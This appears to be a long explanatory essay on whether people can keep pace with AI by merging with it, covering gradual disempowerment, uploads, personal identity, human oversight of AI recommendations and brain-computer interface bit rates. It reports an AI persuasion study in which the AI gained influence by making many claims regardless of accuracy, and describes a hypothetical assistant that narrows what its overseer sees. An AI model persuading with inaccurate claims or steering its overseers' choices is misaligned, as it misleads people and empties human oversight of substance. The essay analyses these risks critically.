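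A person working with a machine is most valuable when her mistakes differ from the machine's. The Conversation published an early version of the objection in reply to Elon Musk, who had suggested that people merge with machines to stay relevant. One example in the article is an airport system that scans faces. Changing less than 1% of a picture could make the system mistake a person for a bicycle, but a human guard might not fall for the same trick. According to the article, though, there will probably be less reason to keep people in the loop as the technology improves.

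Delay can also improve a decision. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, said the decisions would probably have been much riskier if they had to be made in about a day instead of 13. But waiting was possible because both sides waited. If a government deliberates for 13 days while its opponent's machines act within the hour, the outcome may be settled before the government decides.

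An organisation also has more reason to remove the person if it benefits from the time saved but does not pay for the mistakes. A bank that keeps the profits from fast automated trading, while taxpayers cover its collapse, has a reason to remove the person long before the public would want it to. Competition can therefore remove people while their checks still benefit everyone else. Making companies liable for the damage would delay the removal, but could not prevent it once the checks had become useless.

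### Speeding up the person

If the trouble is that people think slowly, they could in theory escape it by uploading their minds, as Chalmers suggested. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what a world of uploads might be like.

In Hanson's scenario, the uploads' economy moves too quickly for anyone with a biological brain to compete in it. But the uploads also compete with one another, and an employer who can copy the best worker has no reason to hire the second best. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as a population made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Someone who uploads herself to keep her place in the world might therefore find no demand for her work.

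Buterin raised the scenario in the interview as a problem for his own proposal. Uploads that want to reproduce would keep copying themselves until nobody had resources to spare for leisure, a condition he compared to the lives of factory workers in the early nineteenth century. He feared that competition might then favour less and less conscious minds because they would take fewer resources to run. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to leave by spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

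Selection is this harsh only if copying is cheap and nothing effectively limits it. A law requiring whoever makes a copy to pay it an income would weaken the pressure a great deal. Without such a rule, closer coupling changes who the competitors are, but competition still removes the least productive human parts.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single jobs and firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies depend on customers, most of whom have money to spend because companies need their work.

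The process starts with the competitive pressure Wiblin described. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that let AI systems decide. As machines replace workers, wages make up a smaller share of the economy, and people have less money to influence what it produces. States come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they lose one reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. An army or police force of machines would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as people might.

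Fixing one problem can create another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are left behind but remain rich, and a worse one, in which they cannot afford necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks this could happen even in a society where everybody loves people and would prefer to give them power. He told 80,000 Hours in another interview that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to look irresponsible, like letting a child operate on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". The hospital would be right to choose the machine, since each such decision might save a patient, but together these decisions would leave people with little to do that anyone else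 depended on.

The best evidence that institutions neglect people they do not need comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing or consulting the public. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, largely because pensioners vote. These examples suggest that rights can outlast the need that helped create them, provided people secure the rights first. However, people still staff the police, the courts and the tax office in these countries, so the examples cannot show what would happen once machines did those jobs.

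In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. Real societies contain unions, parties and movements that react to what they expect to happen, sometimes long before it does. He borrows a historian of war's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

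Jedlička is right that gradual disempowerment is far from inevitable, and that the expectation of it may cause conflict sooner than the technology does. But his objection works better against a forecast of disempowerment than against the claim that competition pushes companies toward it. If one company replaces its workers with machines and halves its costs, its rivals must choose between doing the same and competing at a disadvantage. Workers also need leverage to resist. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so workers who wait until machines can replace them will have lost their best way to apply pressure.

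### Whether politics is a human speciality

Buterin replied to the bird analogy by arguing that intelligence differs from flight. Engineers can specify flight as a mathematical problem and solve it with almost no knowledge of society, but success in the human world often depends on politics, including signalling, deceiving, and seeing through other people's deceptions. He cited Hanson's theory that such games drove the evolution of human intelligence. If so, people may have political abilities that would be hard for machines to match.

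Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with humans at one political skill, persuasion. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the policies, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

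The AI systems beat every group. They moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

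The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. After the researchers used the same AI to coach the debaters, it still led by 4.1 points. That lead disappeared when the coached debaters faced a version of the AI that wrote at human length and speed, but a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

The AI was more persuasive when it made more claims, whether or not they were true. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This should discourage anyone who hopes to keep up by reading what machines tell them.

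The results still leave out much of politics. The conversations involved strangers, lasted about 14 minutes and took place in writing, whereas political success often depends on face-to-face contact and years of favours, threats and kept promises. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In 80,000 Hours' *Bonus*, a compilation of podcast interviews, Hugo Mercier argues that even superhuman AI would not be very persuasive, and the fading gives his argument some support.

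In the experiments, skilled people lost to AI at short written persuasion, which removes one of the more natural examples of a human advantage. But none of the experiments tested a person working with an AI, so they can't show whether a canvasser using an AI would do better than the AI alone.

Buterin also pointed out that today's AI is already an aeroplane built around a bird, because companies train it on huge quantities of text and video that people made. That training explains why the machines are good at imitating people, but it does not give living people a continuing role, because the machines can use what they learned without the people they learned it from. People will remain the best source of information about what they want, but a company can collect that information through a survey or a sale without making anyone part of the system. Buterin conceded that, even if human abilities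 matter in the short term, competition might remove them later.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general reason to expect that people will keep some role. Even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing the work where her disadvantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 200 forms, and a person can write one report or check 10 forms. In the time it takes to check a form, the AI could write half a report, but the person could write only a tenth of one. Total output therefore rises if she checks forms and the AI writes reports.

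The principle guarantees that she can be useful, but not that she will live well. An hour of her checking saves the AI three minutes, so no employer would pay her more for that hour than three minutes of AI time costs. If AI time costs $20 an hour, she earns at most $1 an hour. If sending her the forms and correcting her errors takes more than three minutes of AI time for each hour she works, she earns nothing.

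Her wage is higher when AI time is scarce and expensive, as it may be while companies lack chips and electricity, and it falls as they get more of both. Kulveit and colleagues add that machines might bid up the price of the land, energy and raw materials that people need to live, so a wage that was once enough to live on might no longer be. In a simplified model that they illustrate, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Good pay today for people who work with AI is therefore weak evidence about their pay later.

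Comparative advantage is even less help to someone who wants to understand or direct events. A person who checks forms for a machine has a job but no say over the machine's purposes.

### Customers and laws that require a person

Some customers will pay for a service because a person provides it. Crowds watch marathon runners even though motorcycles are faster, and many people would want a human priest at a funeral. This demand could support many jobs, but its extent is unclear, and preferences can change once the alternative is good enough. In the compilation from 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman expects that people will prefer robot nannies to human ones, even though childcare looks like one of the safest examples. Jobs that depend on this preference also wouldn't give people much influence over AI laboratories or armies.

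Laws can require human involvement even when customers don't demand it. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but they all put two pilots in large passenger jets because regulators require it. No airline loses business by complying, since its rivals must comply too. A similar rule could require a human decision before a machine denies someone a loan or launches a weapon.

Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. More burdensome rules give people a stronger incentive to evade them. A second pilot adds modestly to the cost of a flight, but the person in the earlier example makes the work eleven times slower, and later a thousand times slower. If only some countries adopt the rules, the countries that give people the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

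The rule would also have to specify how much the person must do. If it requires only a human signature, a company can comply by having an employee sign every 36 seconds, without changing any result. Requiring her to spend a minimum time on each case, or to be able to explain it, would protect her role better but cost more. Legislators could reasonably accept that cost for prison sentences and military strikes, but it would be hard to defend for the millions of small decisions that together shape an economy.

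Kulveit and colleagues also propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. A delegate avoids the delay of waiting for its owner to approve each step. But it gives her influence only to the extent that it is loyal, and she would have little time to check whether it is.

### Banning systems that work alone

A government that wanted to protect hybrids completely could forbid advanced AI that works without a person. Wiblin saw that the case for merging depends on whether such a ban is possible, and called it "a heavy lift". Buterin had suggested that the politics might become easier if brain-computer interfaces attracted billions of dollars in investment, because their makers would then have the money and the motive to argue that AI separate from people is the dangerous kind. Such a lobby might well get a law passed, but it would also have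 a commercial reason to exaggerate what its devices contribute.

Enforcement would be harder. Buterin observed in the same interview that nuclear weapons inspectors had a clear line between what was allowed and what was not, and that nobody has found an equally clear line for AI. A ban on machine-only systems would need an especially subtle one. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to know whether the people there do anything useful, they would have to study how the work changes when those people are absent. Inspectors would also have to look in more places as computers improve, because a system that needs a data centre today may eventually run on a laptop.

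A limit on the speed or scale of the machines would be easier to check. It would also address the cause of the problem, since including a person adds little delay to a system that already runs at human pace. In the persuasion experiments, the slowed AI lost its whole advantage over the best human competitors. But a limit strict enough to remove that advantage everywhere would also remove most of what people want from fast machines, so every company and country subject to it would have a strong reason to cheat.

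## Whether the coupled person remains the same person and stays in control

Laws, liability or gaps in the machines' abilities might keep a person inside a fast hybrid system, but she would gain little if the coupling turned her into someone else or if she just went along with the machine's decisions. The danger of becoming someone else arises mainly with implants and uploading, whereas a machine can steer a person's decisions even through an ordinary screen.

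### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Whether a machine is steering a person depends partly on what counts as part of the person. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include objects outside the skull. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers reasoned that if a brain implant turned the shape, that would count as thinking, so using the button should count too.

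Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Four features make the case convincing:

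1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether belief requires the fourth feature, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

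Clark and Chalmers do not require a fast connection for a device to count as part of someone's mind. They imagined a woman whose own memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and concluded that she still has beliefs as long as she can retrieve them. On this view, a device can be part of a person's mind without being in her head, so the case for implants has to rest on what they let her do.

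AI assistants fit the list badly. A phone can keep one available all day, but the more automatically a user accepts its answers, the closer it comes to being part of her mind and the less likely she is to notice its errors. It also produces conclusions she has never considered, whereas Otto wrote his own entries. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe something a stranger had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. If belief requires the fourth feature, Otto would not believe the stranger's entry, and most of an assistant's output would not count as its user's belief either.

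### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher Susan Schneider asks how much of a brain a machine could take over before the person was gone. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design, where customers can buy mathematical genius or access to the thoughts of people they love (Library of Congress, 2025). *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes another of the shop's products, Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

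In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book, Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves could end their lives without knowing it, even if every operation were medically safe. They might permanently lose consciousness, or the conscious being that remained might be someone else.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a procedure that makes the question especially hard:

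1. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron and learns how the neuron responds to signals.
2. Once the device can reproduce those responses, it takes the neuron's place and exchanges the same signals with the surrounding cells.
3. The process continues with the next neuron, over hours or years.
4. Eventually no neurons remain, and a computer outside the body may be doing all the processing.

If every device copies its neuron perfectly, the patient behaves just as she would have without the procedure and keeps saying that she is conscious. Chalmers considers it far more plausible that she stays fully conscious throughout than that her consciousness vanishes suddenly or fades. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to end it, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely reporting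 full colour.

The argument is persuasive if perfect copies are possible, which Chalmers assumes. Schneider proposes a "chip test" in which surgeons would replace a part of a patient's brain involved in consciousness with a chip, and researchers would look for signs, including the patient's own reports, that she had lost some of her experience. The test could expose a bad chip, but it could not settle Chalmers's case, because a patient with perfect copies would give the same reports whether or not she experienced anything.

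A person may also die even though consciousness continues. If a woman had an exact twin with the same kind of experiences, killing the woman would still end her life. Survival must therefore require more than the same kind of experiences continuing, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

On the psychological continuity theory, a person survives if her later mental life grows out of her earlier one in the right way, through memories, beliefs and character. Perfect replacements for her neurons would preserve all of that, so she would survive even if her whole mind ran on silicon. On the bodily continuity theory, she survives only as long as her living brain or body does. She can lose some neurons, as stroke patients do, but if the replacement continues, at some point too little of her brain remains and she dies, even though the replacement still talks in her voice. No one could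 say exactly which neuron's loss kills her, just as no one can say which hair's loss makes a man bald.

Copying a mind raises a problem for the psychological theory. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider uses as an example, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. Afterwards, he is horrified to find himself still in the scanner. The android has his memories and may claim to be him, but they cannot both be Jake. Schneider suggests that survival might also require a continuous path through space and time. In that case the android would not be Jake, and no one else could survive as an upload made by scanning.

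Gradual replacement seems safer because it leaves only one candidate for being the original person, in one place. But if replacing one neuron an hour preserves the patient, it is hard to see why replacing them all within a second would not, even though that looks very much like destroying her and building a copy. Defenders of the bodily theory have to explain why replacing neurons with chips would be fatal when living bodies constantly replace their molecules without harm. They can answer that a body keeps itself alive by replacing molecules, while the chips gradually end its life. Chalmers leans towards the psychological theory but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before any upload that destroyed his brain.

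The two theories have different implications for the degrees of coupling:

| Degree of coupling | If psychological continuity matters | If bodily continuity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, chatbot, AI agents or wearable sensors | She survives, though her habits and opinions may change | She survives |
| Implant that reads | She survives | She survives |
| Implant that also writes | She survives unless it radically changes her memories or character | She survives, whatever happens to her character |
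| Gradual replacement of the brain | She survives if her memories and character carry over | She dies at some unclear point |
| Uploading | She may survive, but copies make the answer doubtful | She dies if the procedure destroys her brain, and otherwise stays behind |

Neither theory gives reason to think that using a chatbot or one of today's implants threatens a person's survival. More ambitious devices carry more risk. The gradual replacement of neurons that Chalmers describes would do little to help someone understand more, because each substitute does what the old neuron did. She would think as before, though perhaps faster. Better thinking would require parts that work differently. Continuity can survive a good deal of change, as it does when children grow into adults, but Turner and Schneider point out that radical changes to memory or personality could break it.

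According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, people usually want to become posthuman because they care about surviving into that future themselves, and they think it possible because they regard a person as a pattern that could continue in another material. The paper follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in arguing that if people are only patterns, personal survival does not matter in the way they assumed, so the two reasons conflict.

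Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, which might then have many instances, as a book has many copies. Turner and Schneider deny that minds are abstract, because minds exist in time and cause people to act. If both claims are right, uploading can't preserve a person.

No experiment seems able to settle whether an enhanced person remains the same person, so Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute, much as clinics counsel patients before genetic tests. That would be sensible for anything like Merge, but it would not protect a customer who remained the same person and lost control. On the bodily theory, for example, a company could change most of a woman's opinions through an implant and she would still be the same person.

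### Authorship, veto and comprehension

A person has authorship of an action if it starts from her goals, a veto if she can stop it, and comprehension if she knows what she is approving. A person can have some of these without the others. A patient who has her appendix out wants to get well and could have refused the operation, but may understand little of what the surgeon does. A conscript may understand an order perfectly even though the goal is not his and he cannot refuse.

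An implant could make it unclear whether an action is the user's own. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) ask whether a device might carry out a command triggered by an automatic thought that its user had little or no control over. People suppress many impulses before acting on them, and the faster link that Buterin wants would leave them less time to do so.

Work on a screen leaves more time, though often not enough. Suppose a woman who buys supplies for a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads requests from the wards, drafts the orders, ranks the suppliers and recommends one for each order. If she approves 200 recommendations a day and works eight hours without a break, she has 144 seconds for each.

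She has authorship in a broad sense, because she told the assistant to keep the wards supplied at a reasonable cost. But the assistant decides what is reasonable whenever cost and quality conflict. It also chooses what she sees. If it shows her three of 40 suppliers, she can reject all three and still know nothing about the other 37.

Her authorship could shrink further if the assistant learns from her approvals. On busy days she accepts the top suggestion, and the assistant treats that as evidence of what she wants. After a year, its record of her preferences might be mostly its own earlier suggestions.

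She can veto a recommendation with a click, but she has to know which ones to reject. Suppose that 10 of the 200 recommendations are bad. If she picks 20 at random and studies each for 15 minutes, she uses five hours and on average finds one of the bad ones. She then has a minute for each of the remaining 180. She would do better to study the riskiest 20, but if the assistant rates the risks, she is relying on it to point out its own mistakes. Rejecting an order also creates work, because she must then place one herself or let the ward wait. If she hasn't placed an order by hand for two years, she may have forgotten how.

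Her approval rate shows little about how well she understands the recommendations. If she approves 98% of them, the assistant may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. Her manager could check whether she is still reading by planting orders with known faults. If she misses them, the main effect of her approval is that she can be blamed for the assistant's mistakes.

She might gain control by approving fewer orders herself. She could write rules for the routine orders, let the assistant place those orders and check a sample later. She would then spend 15 minutes on each of the 20 orders that her rules marked as costly, unusual or dangerous to patients. She would no longer veto individual boxes of gloves, but she would understand the decisions she still made. This works for goods that the hospital can return. It would be a poor way to decide which patients to send home, because a mistake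 could kill someone before she checked the sample.

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people at planned steps in the work so that they notice critical issues. She also warns that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then nobody can repair the system when it fails. Friction is useful at 20 well-chosen points a day, but 200 would probably train people to click through the checks faster.

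### Who controls the machine part

The hospital buyer's control also depends on the company that supplies her assistant, which could program it to favour its own products or those of its partners. Erler and Müller raise this danger for AI advisers in general. They suggest that independent bodies certify the advisers and that the advisers give detailed reasons for each recommendation. Certification would help most against crude bias. It would have to continue after the sale, because an update can change the advice every customer receives even when no customer's goals have changed.

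A supplier can also withdraw the machine part. Turner and Schneider take this possibility from science fiction, in which corporations cut people off from their implants, but something close to it has already happened. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant for blind people, stopped supporting the device while patients still had it in their eyes, and they could hardly switch to another supplier.

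The extended mind thesis offers one argument for protecting such people. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. On that view, a thief who took Otto's notebook would be doing something close to damaging his memory. The argument is less convincing for an assistant that only partly meets their conditions. But legislators don't have to decide where minds end to require long notice, a right to keep the last working version, or money set aside for repairs.

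Turner and Schneider suggest that a device that is part of a patient's own cognition arguably makes her more autonomous, since she no longer depends on something external. That may be true of Otto, who writes his own notes. But someone whose memory runs on a rented server depends on the server's owner, even if the server counts as part of her mind.

Outsiders could also interfere. Erler and Müller write that hackers might steal data from a brain-computer interface, take over the equipment it controls or, if the implant also sends signals into the brain, change those signals. Changing the signals would violate what they call cognitive liberty, the freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. They propose security standards for the devices and liability for manufacturers when a fault causes harm.

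Neural data is a subtler source of power. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, and employers are interested in similar devices. Erler and Müller report doubts about their accuracy. Even a correct reading may not show whether a worker is absorbed in her work or her phone. For now, people have more reason to worry that a school or employer will punish them based on poor measurements than that it will read their thoughts. Decoding particular thoughts gives only probable results and often depends on other information, such as the person's past behavior.

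With better data, a company that recorded its users' fatigue and also advised them on decisions could present its doubtful recommendations when they were least alert. An employer negotiating a salary could learn that an applicant was delighted with an offer even if she kept a straight face. Erler and Müller are not convinced that monitoring attention must violate mental privacy, since teachers already notice which pupils are daydreaming. Unlike a teacher's glance, however, a monitoring device can leave a second-by-second record that somebody could sell or use years later.

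### Evidence that people are handing over decisions

In October 2026, CBS News reported fears that people would end up as thoughtless "approvers" of AI decisions, and Landymore (2026) retold the story in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Both articles draw on a paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on economic reasoning and historical comparison rather than measurements of how many decisions people hand over.

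Some of the press coverage that seems to support the paper also comes from one of its authors, David Krueger. He told L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, but he gave no figures. He is probably right that delegation is increasing, since companies, consumers and governments are all giving more work to AI agents. But CBS News describes tracking how much work people cede to AI as a first step in slowing the process, which suggests that good indicators are still lacking. Experiments can test whether individuals accept bad advice, but they can't measure how much of a society's decision-making has moved to machines.

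### The long history of dependence

People have always depended on tools and institutions they do not understand. Few passengers could explain a jet engine, and few savers know what their bank does with their money. Clark and Chalmers say people hand over part of their thinking to language, books, slide rules and accountants. City-dwellers could not live for long without farms and water mains, and this has not made them less human. Their example counts against the fear of the philosophers Sandy Boucher and John Kendall Hawkins, quoted in Futurism, of a point after which people could not live without machines "without ceasing to function as human beings".

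Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants to invest for his retirement but doesn't want to learn how. He leaves most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. They see nothing to criticise in this, even if he never becomes good at investing.

Like the shipowner who knows nothing of navigation, Theodore set the goal himself and keeps a veto, because he can judge the results and dismiss his adviser. Thousands of human advisers rarely make the same mistake at the same time, but if one company's model advised millions of savers, a single faulty update could misdirect them all, and fewer people might still have the skill to notice. Having several suppliers and continuing to train human experts would reduce that danger while still letting Theodore delegate.

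Moral decisions are harder to delegate. Erler and Müller think that someone who always deferred to a moral adviser, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of herself. They are more comfortable with an adviser that questions its user until she reaches a better view of her own. Voting raises a similar problem. A voter does not need to know how the tax office calculates her bill, but if she votes as her assistant recommends and cannot say why, whoever controls the assistant can decide how she votes.

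## How much information passes between brains and machines

To question a machine's advice, a person has to take it in and respond. Engineers measure such an exchange by its throughput, the number of bits of usable information that pass through a link each second. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough for a choice among 1,024. A faster link should help people keep pace if the link is what holds them back, as the "bandwidth problem" implies, but it will help much less if the limit lies in the brain itself.

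### The unaided baseline

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They estimate how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. For example, a very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit on average, compared with about five if all keys were equally likely, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. She slows down sharply if she has to copy random letters.

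Slow fingers do not explain the figure. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a blindfold competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second before he starts to solve it. A record holder at memorising shuffled packs of cards managed about 18. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister argues that perception, speech and movement all run at roughly the same speed, so neither the hand nor the voice is much of a bottleneck. Researchers have measured people's information rates since 1952. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the psychologist Hick's finding that each doubling of the options in a simple choice lengthened people's reaction time by the same amount.

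Far more information reaches the senses than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister calculate that the cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 gigabits per second, so a person acts on roughly one bit in every hundred million. How much the brain compresses this input is uncertain. *The restless brain*, an earlier review, put the flow out of the eye at a hundredth of Zheng and Meister's figure, but also estimated that 100 bits per second or fewer reach awareness.

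The rates that Zheng and Meister collected vary more than their round number suggests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Some of this variation arises because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Listeners need many of the extra bits only to identify the words. The reading row matters most for people who work with machines, because people can read text about three or four times as fast as a very good typist can produce it.

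### Objections to the figure

Zheng and Meister leave out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that they had ignored the unconscious signals that control movement, though he accepted their figure for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second would take about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats every joint as free to jump to any of ten positions at any moment, so it overstates the information in a real posture, for the same reason that counting keys overstates the information in English. The general point is still sound, but it matters more to someone who wants to move a robotic arm naturally than to someone who wants to follow events or give orders.

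A harder objection is that people might think much faster than they can act, and that tests of behaviour would miss this. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but gives reasons to doubt that thought is faster by orders of magnitude. A skilled cube solver moves quickly but makes only a few decisions a second, while practised movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Jiang also notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution while their rhythms kept much the same timing, perhaps because muscles set the pace. That is suggestive at best, because a brain that evolved to run a body could still think faster than the body moves. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but he added that nobody really knows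 why it exists.

A low rate of information transfer limits some ways of keeping pace more than others. Bits measure how many options a choice rules out, regardless of the stakes, so a minister who answers yes or no to a declaration of war conveys one bit. A person can direct machines with a few bits per second if the right options reach her, but she cannot compete with them at that rate. According to Zheng and Meister, organisers of tournaments in the video game StarCraft limit machines that play against people to a rate of actions that a human can sustain. Zheng and Meister also expect engineers to rebuild the roads for much faster machines once the last human driver retires, and advise people to stay off them.

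### How a brain-computer interface works

A BCI bypasses the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a 45-year-old man uses at home. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and his speech is very hard to understand. The system turns his attempts to speak into text in five steps:

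1. **Sensor.** Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech.
2. **Signal.** When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up electrical activity from individual neurons and from the tissue around them. Wires through the skin carry it to a computer, which divides it into short slices of time.
3. **Decoder.** Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
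4. **Output.** The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.
5. **Feedback.** He sees the words, corrects them if he wants to, and rates their accuracy. The software keeps retraining itself as the signals drift.

In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the neurosurgeon Matthew Willsey compares the process to dictating a message to a phone, with neural activity in place of sound. As with dictation, the language model fills gaps with what people usually say. This makes ordinary sentences more accurate but can make unusual ones more commonplace.

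Most of what the electrodes record never becomes output. If a computer samples each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second and stores 16 bits each time, it collects about 120 megabits per second. The man communicates at about 56 words a minute, or roughly 5 bits per second if each character carries one bit. Jiang therefore distinguishes between the capacity of the interface, the information a decoder can extract, and what the user expresses. Doubling the number of electrodes does not double how much a person has to say, but extra electrodes can still be worthwhile because the evidence for a single word is scattered through noisy activity, and a wider recording makes the decoder more reliable.

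### Measuring a cursor

For cursor control, researchers often use the achieved bit rate. The user selects targets in a grid, and the researchers calculate:

achieved bit rate = log2(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ time in seconds

Here *N* is the number of targets. The formula subtracts one from it because one target serves as a delete key, and it subtracts wrong selections because undoing each one takes another selection. Suppose the grid has 36 targets and the user makes 32 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute. The base-2 logarithm of 35 is about 5.13, and 30 net selections a minute is one every two seconds, so the rate is about 2.6 bits per second.

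The formula treats every target as equally likely, which suits a random grid but overstates the information in typing. Someone who types 110 characters a minute without mistakes on a 30-key layout scores about 8.9 bits per second by this formula, but only 1.8 if each character counts as one bit of English. The very good typist whom Zheng and Meister put at 10 bits per second would score about 49 by the same formula, so a company that compared its 8.9 with their 10 would appear much closer to matching that typist than it is.

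### What patients have achieved

Card and colleagues measured their participant's cursor control at 2.9 bits per second. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, announced in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second on the company's own grid test, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. The patient's figure was a best score reported by a company with a commercial interest in the result, but it suggests that a good implant can come close to a mouse at pointing.

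The best recent typing result comes from a system that paralysed people use by attempting to move their fingers. Each of 30 finger movements stands for a letter, a space or a punctuation mark. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Brain implant lets paralyzed patients type with their thoughts at near-able-bodied speeds*, reports that one of two participants reached 110 characters a minute, or 22 words, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*. The faster man started at 30 to 40 characters a minute. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* attributes his improvement to practice, because the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy was stable while he sped up. Healthy people improve similarly when they learn a new keyboard.

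Decoding speech is faster. The man in Card and colleagues' trial used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, kept a full-time job, and communicated almost two million words.

| System | Participants | Speed | Errors | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 56 words a minute in daily life | 0.8% of words in a test with set sentences; he rated about 8% of everyday sentences incorrect | Over 3,800 hours in 19 months |
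| Cursor (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 2.9 bits per second | Subtracted in the bit rate | About two hours a day once available |
| Attempted finger movements (Rock-Torcivia; The Brighter Side of News) | 2 | 22 and about 9 words a minute | 1.6% of words for the faster participant | Repeated sessions at home |

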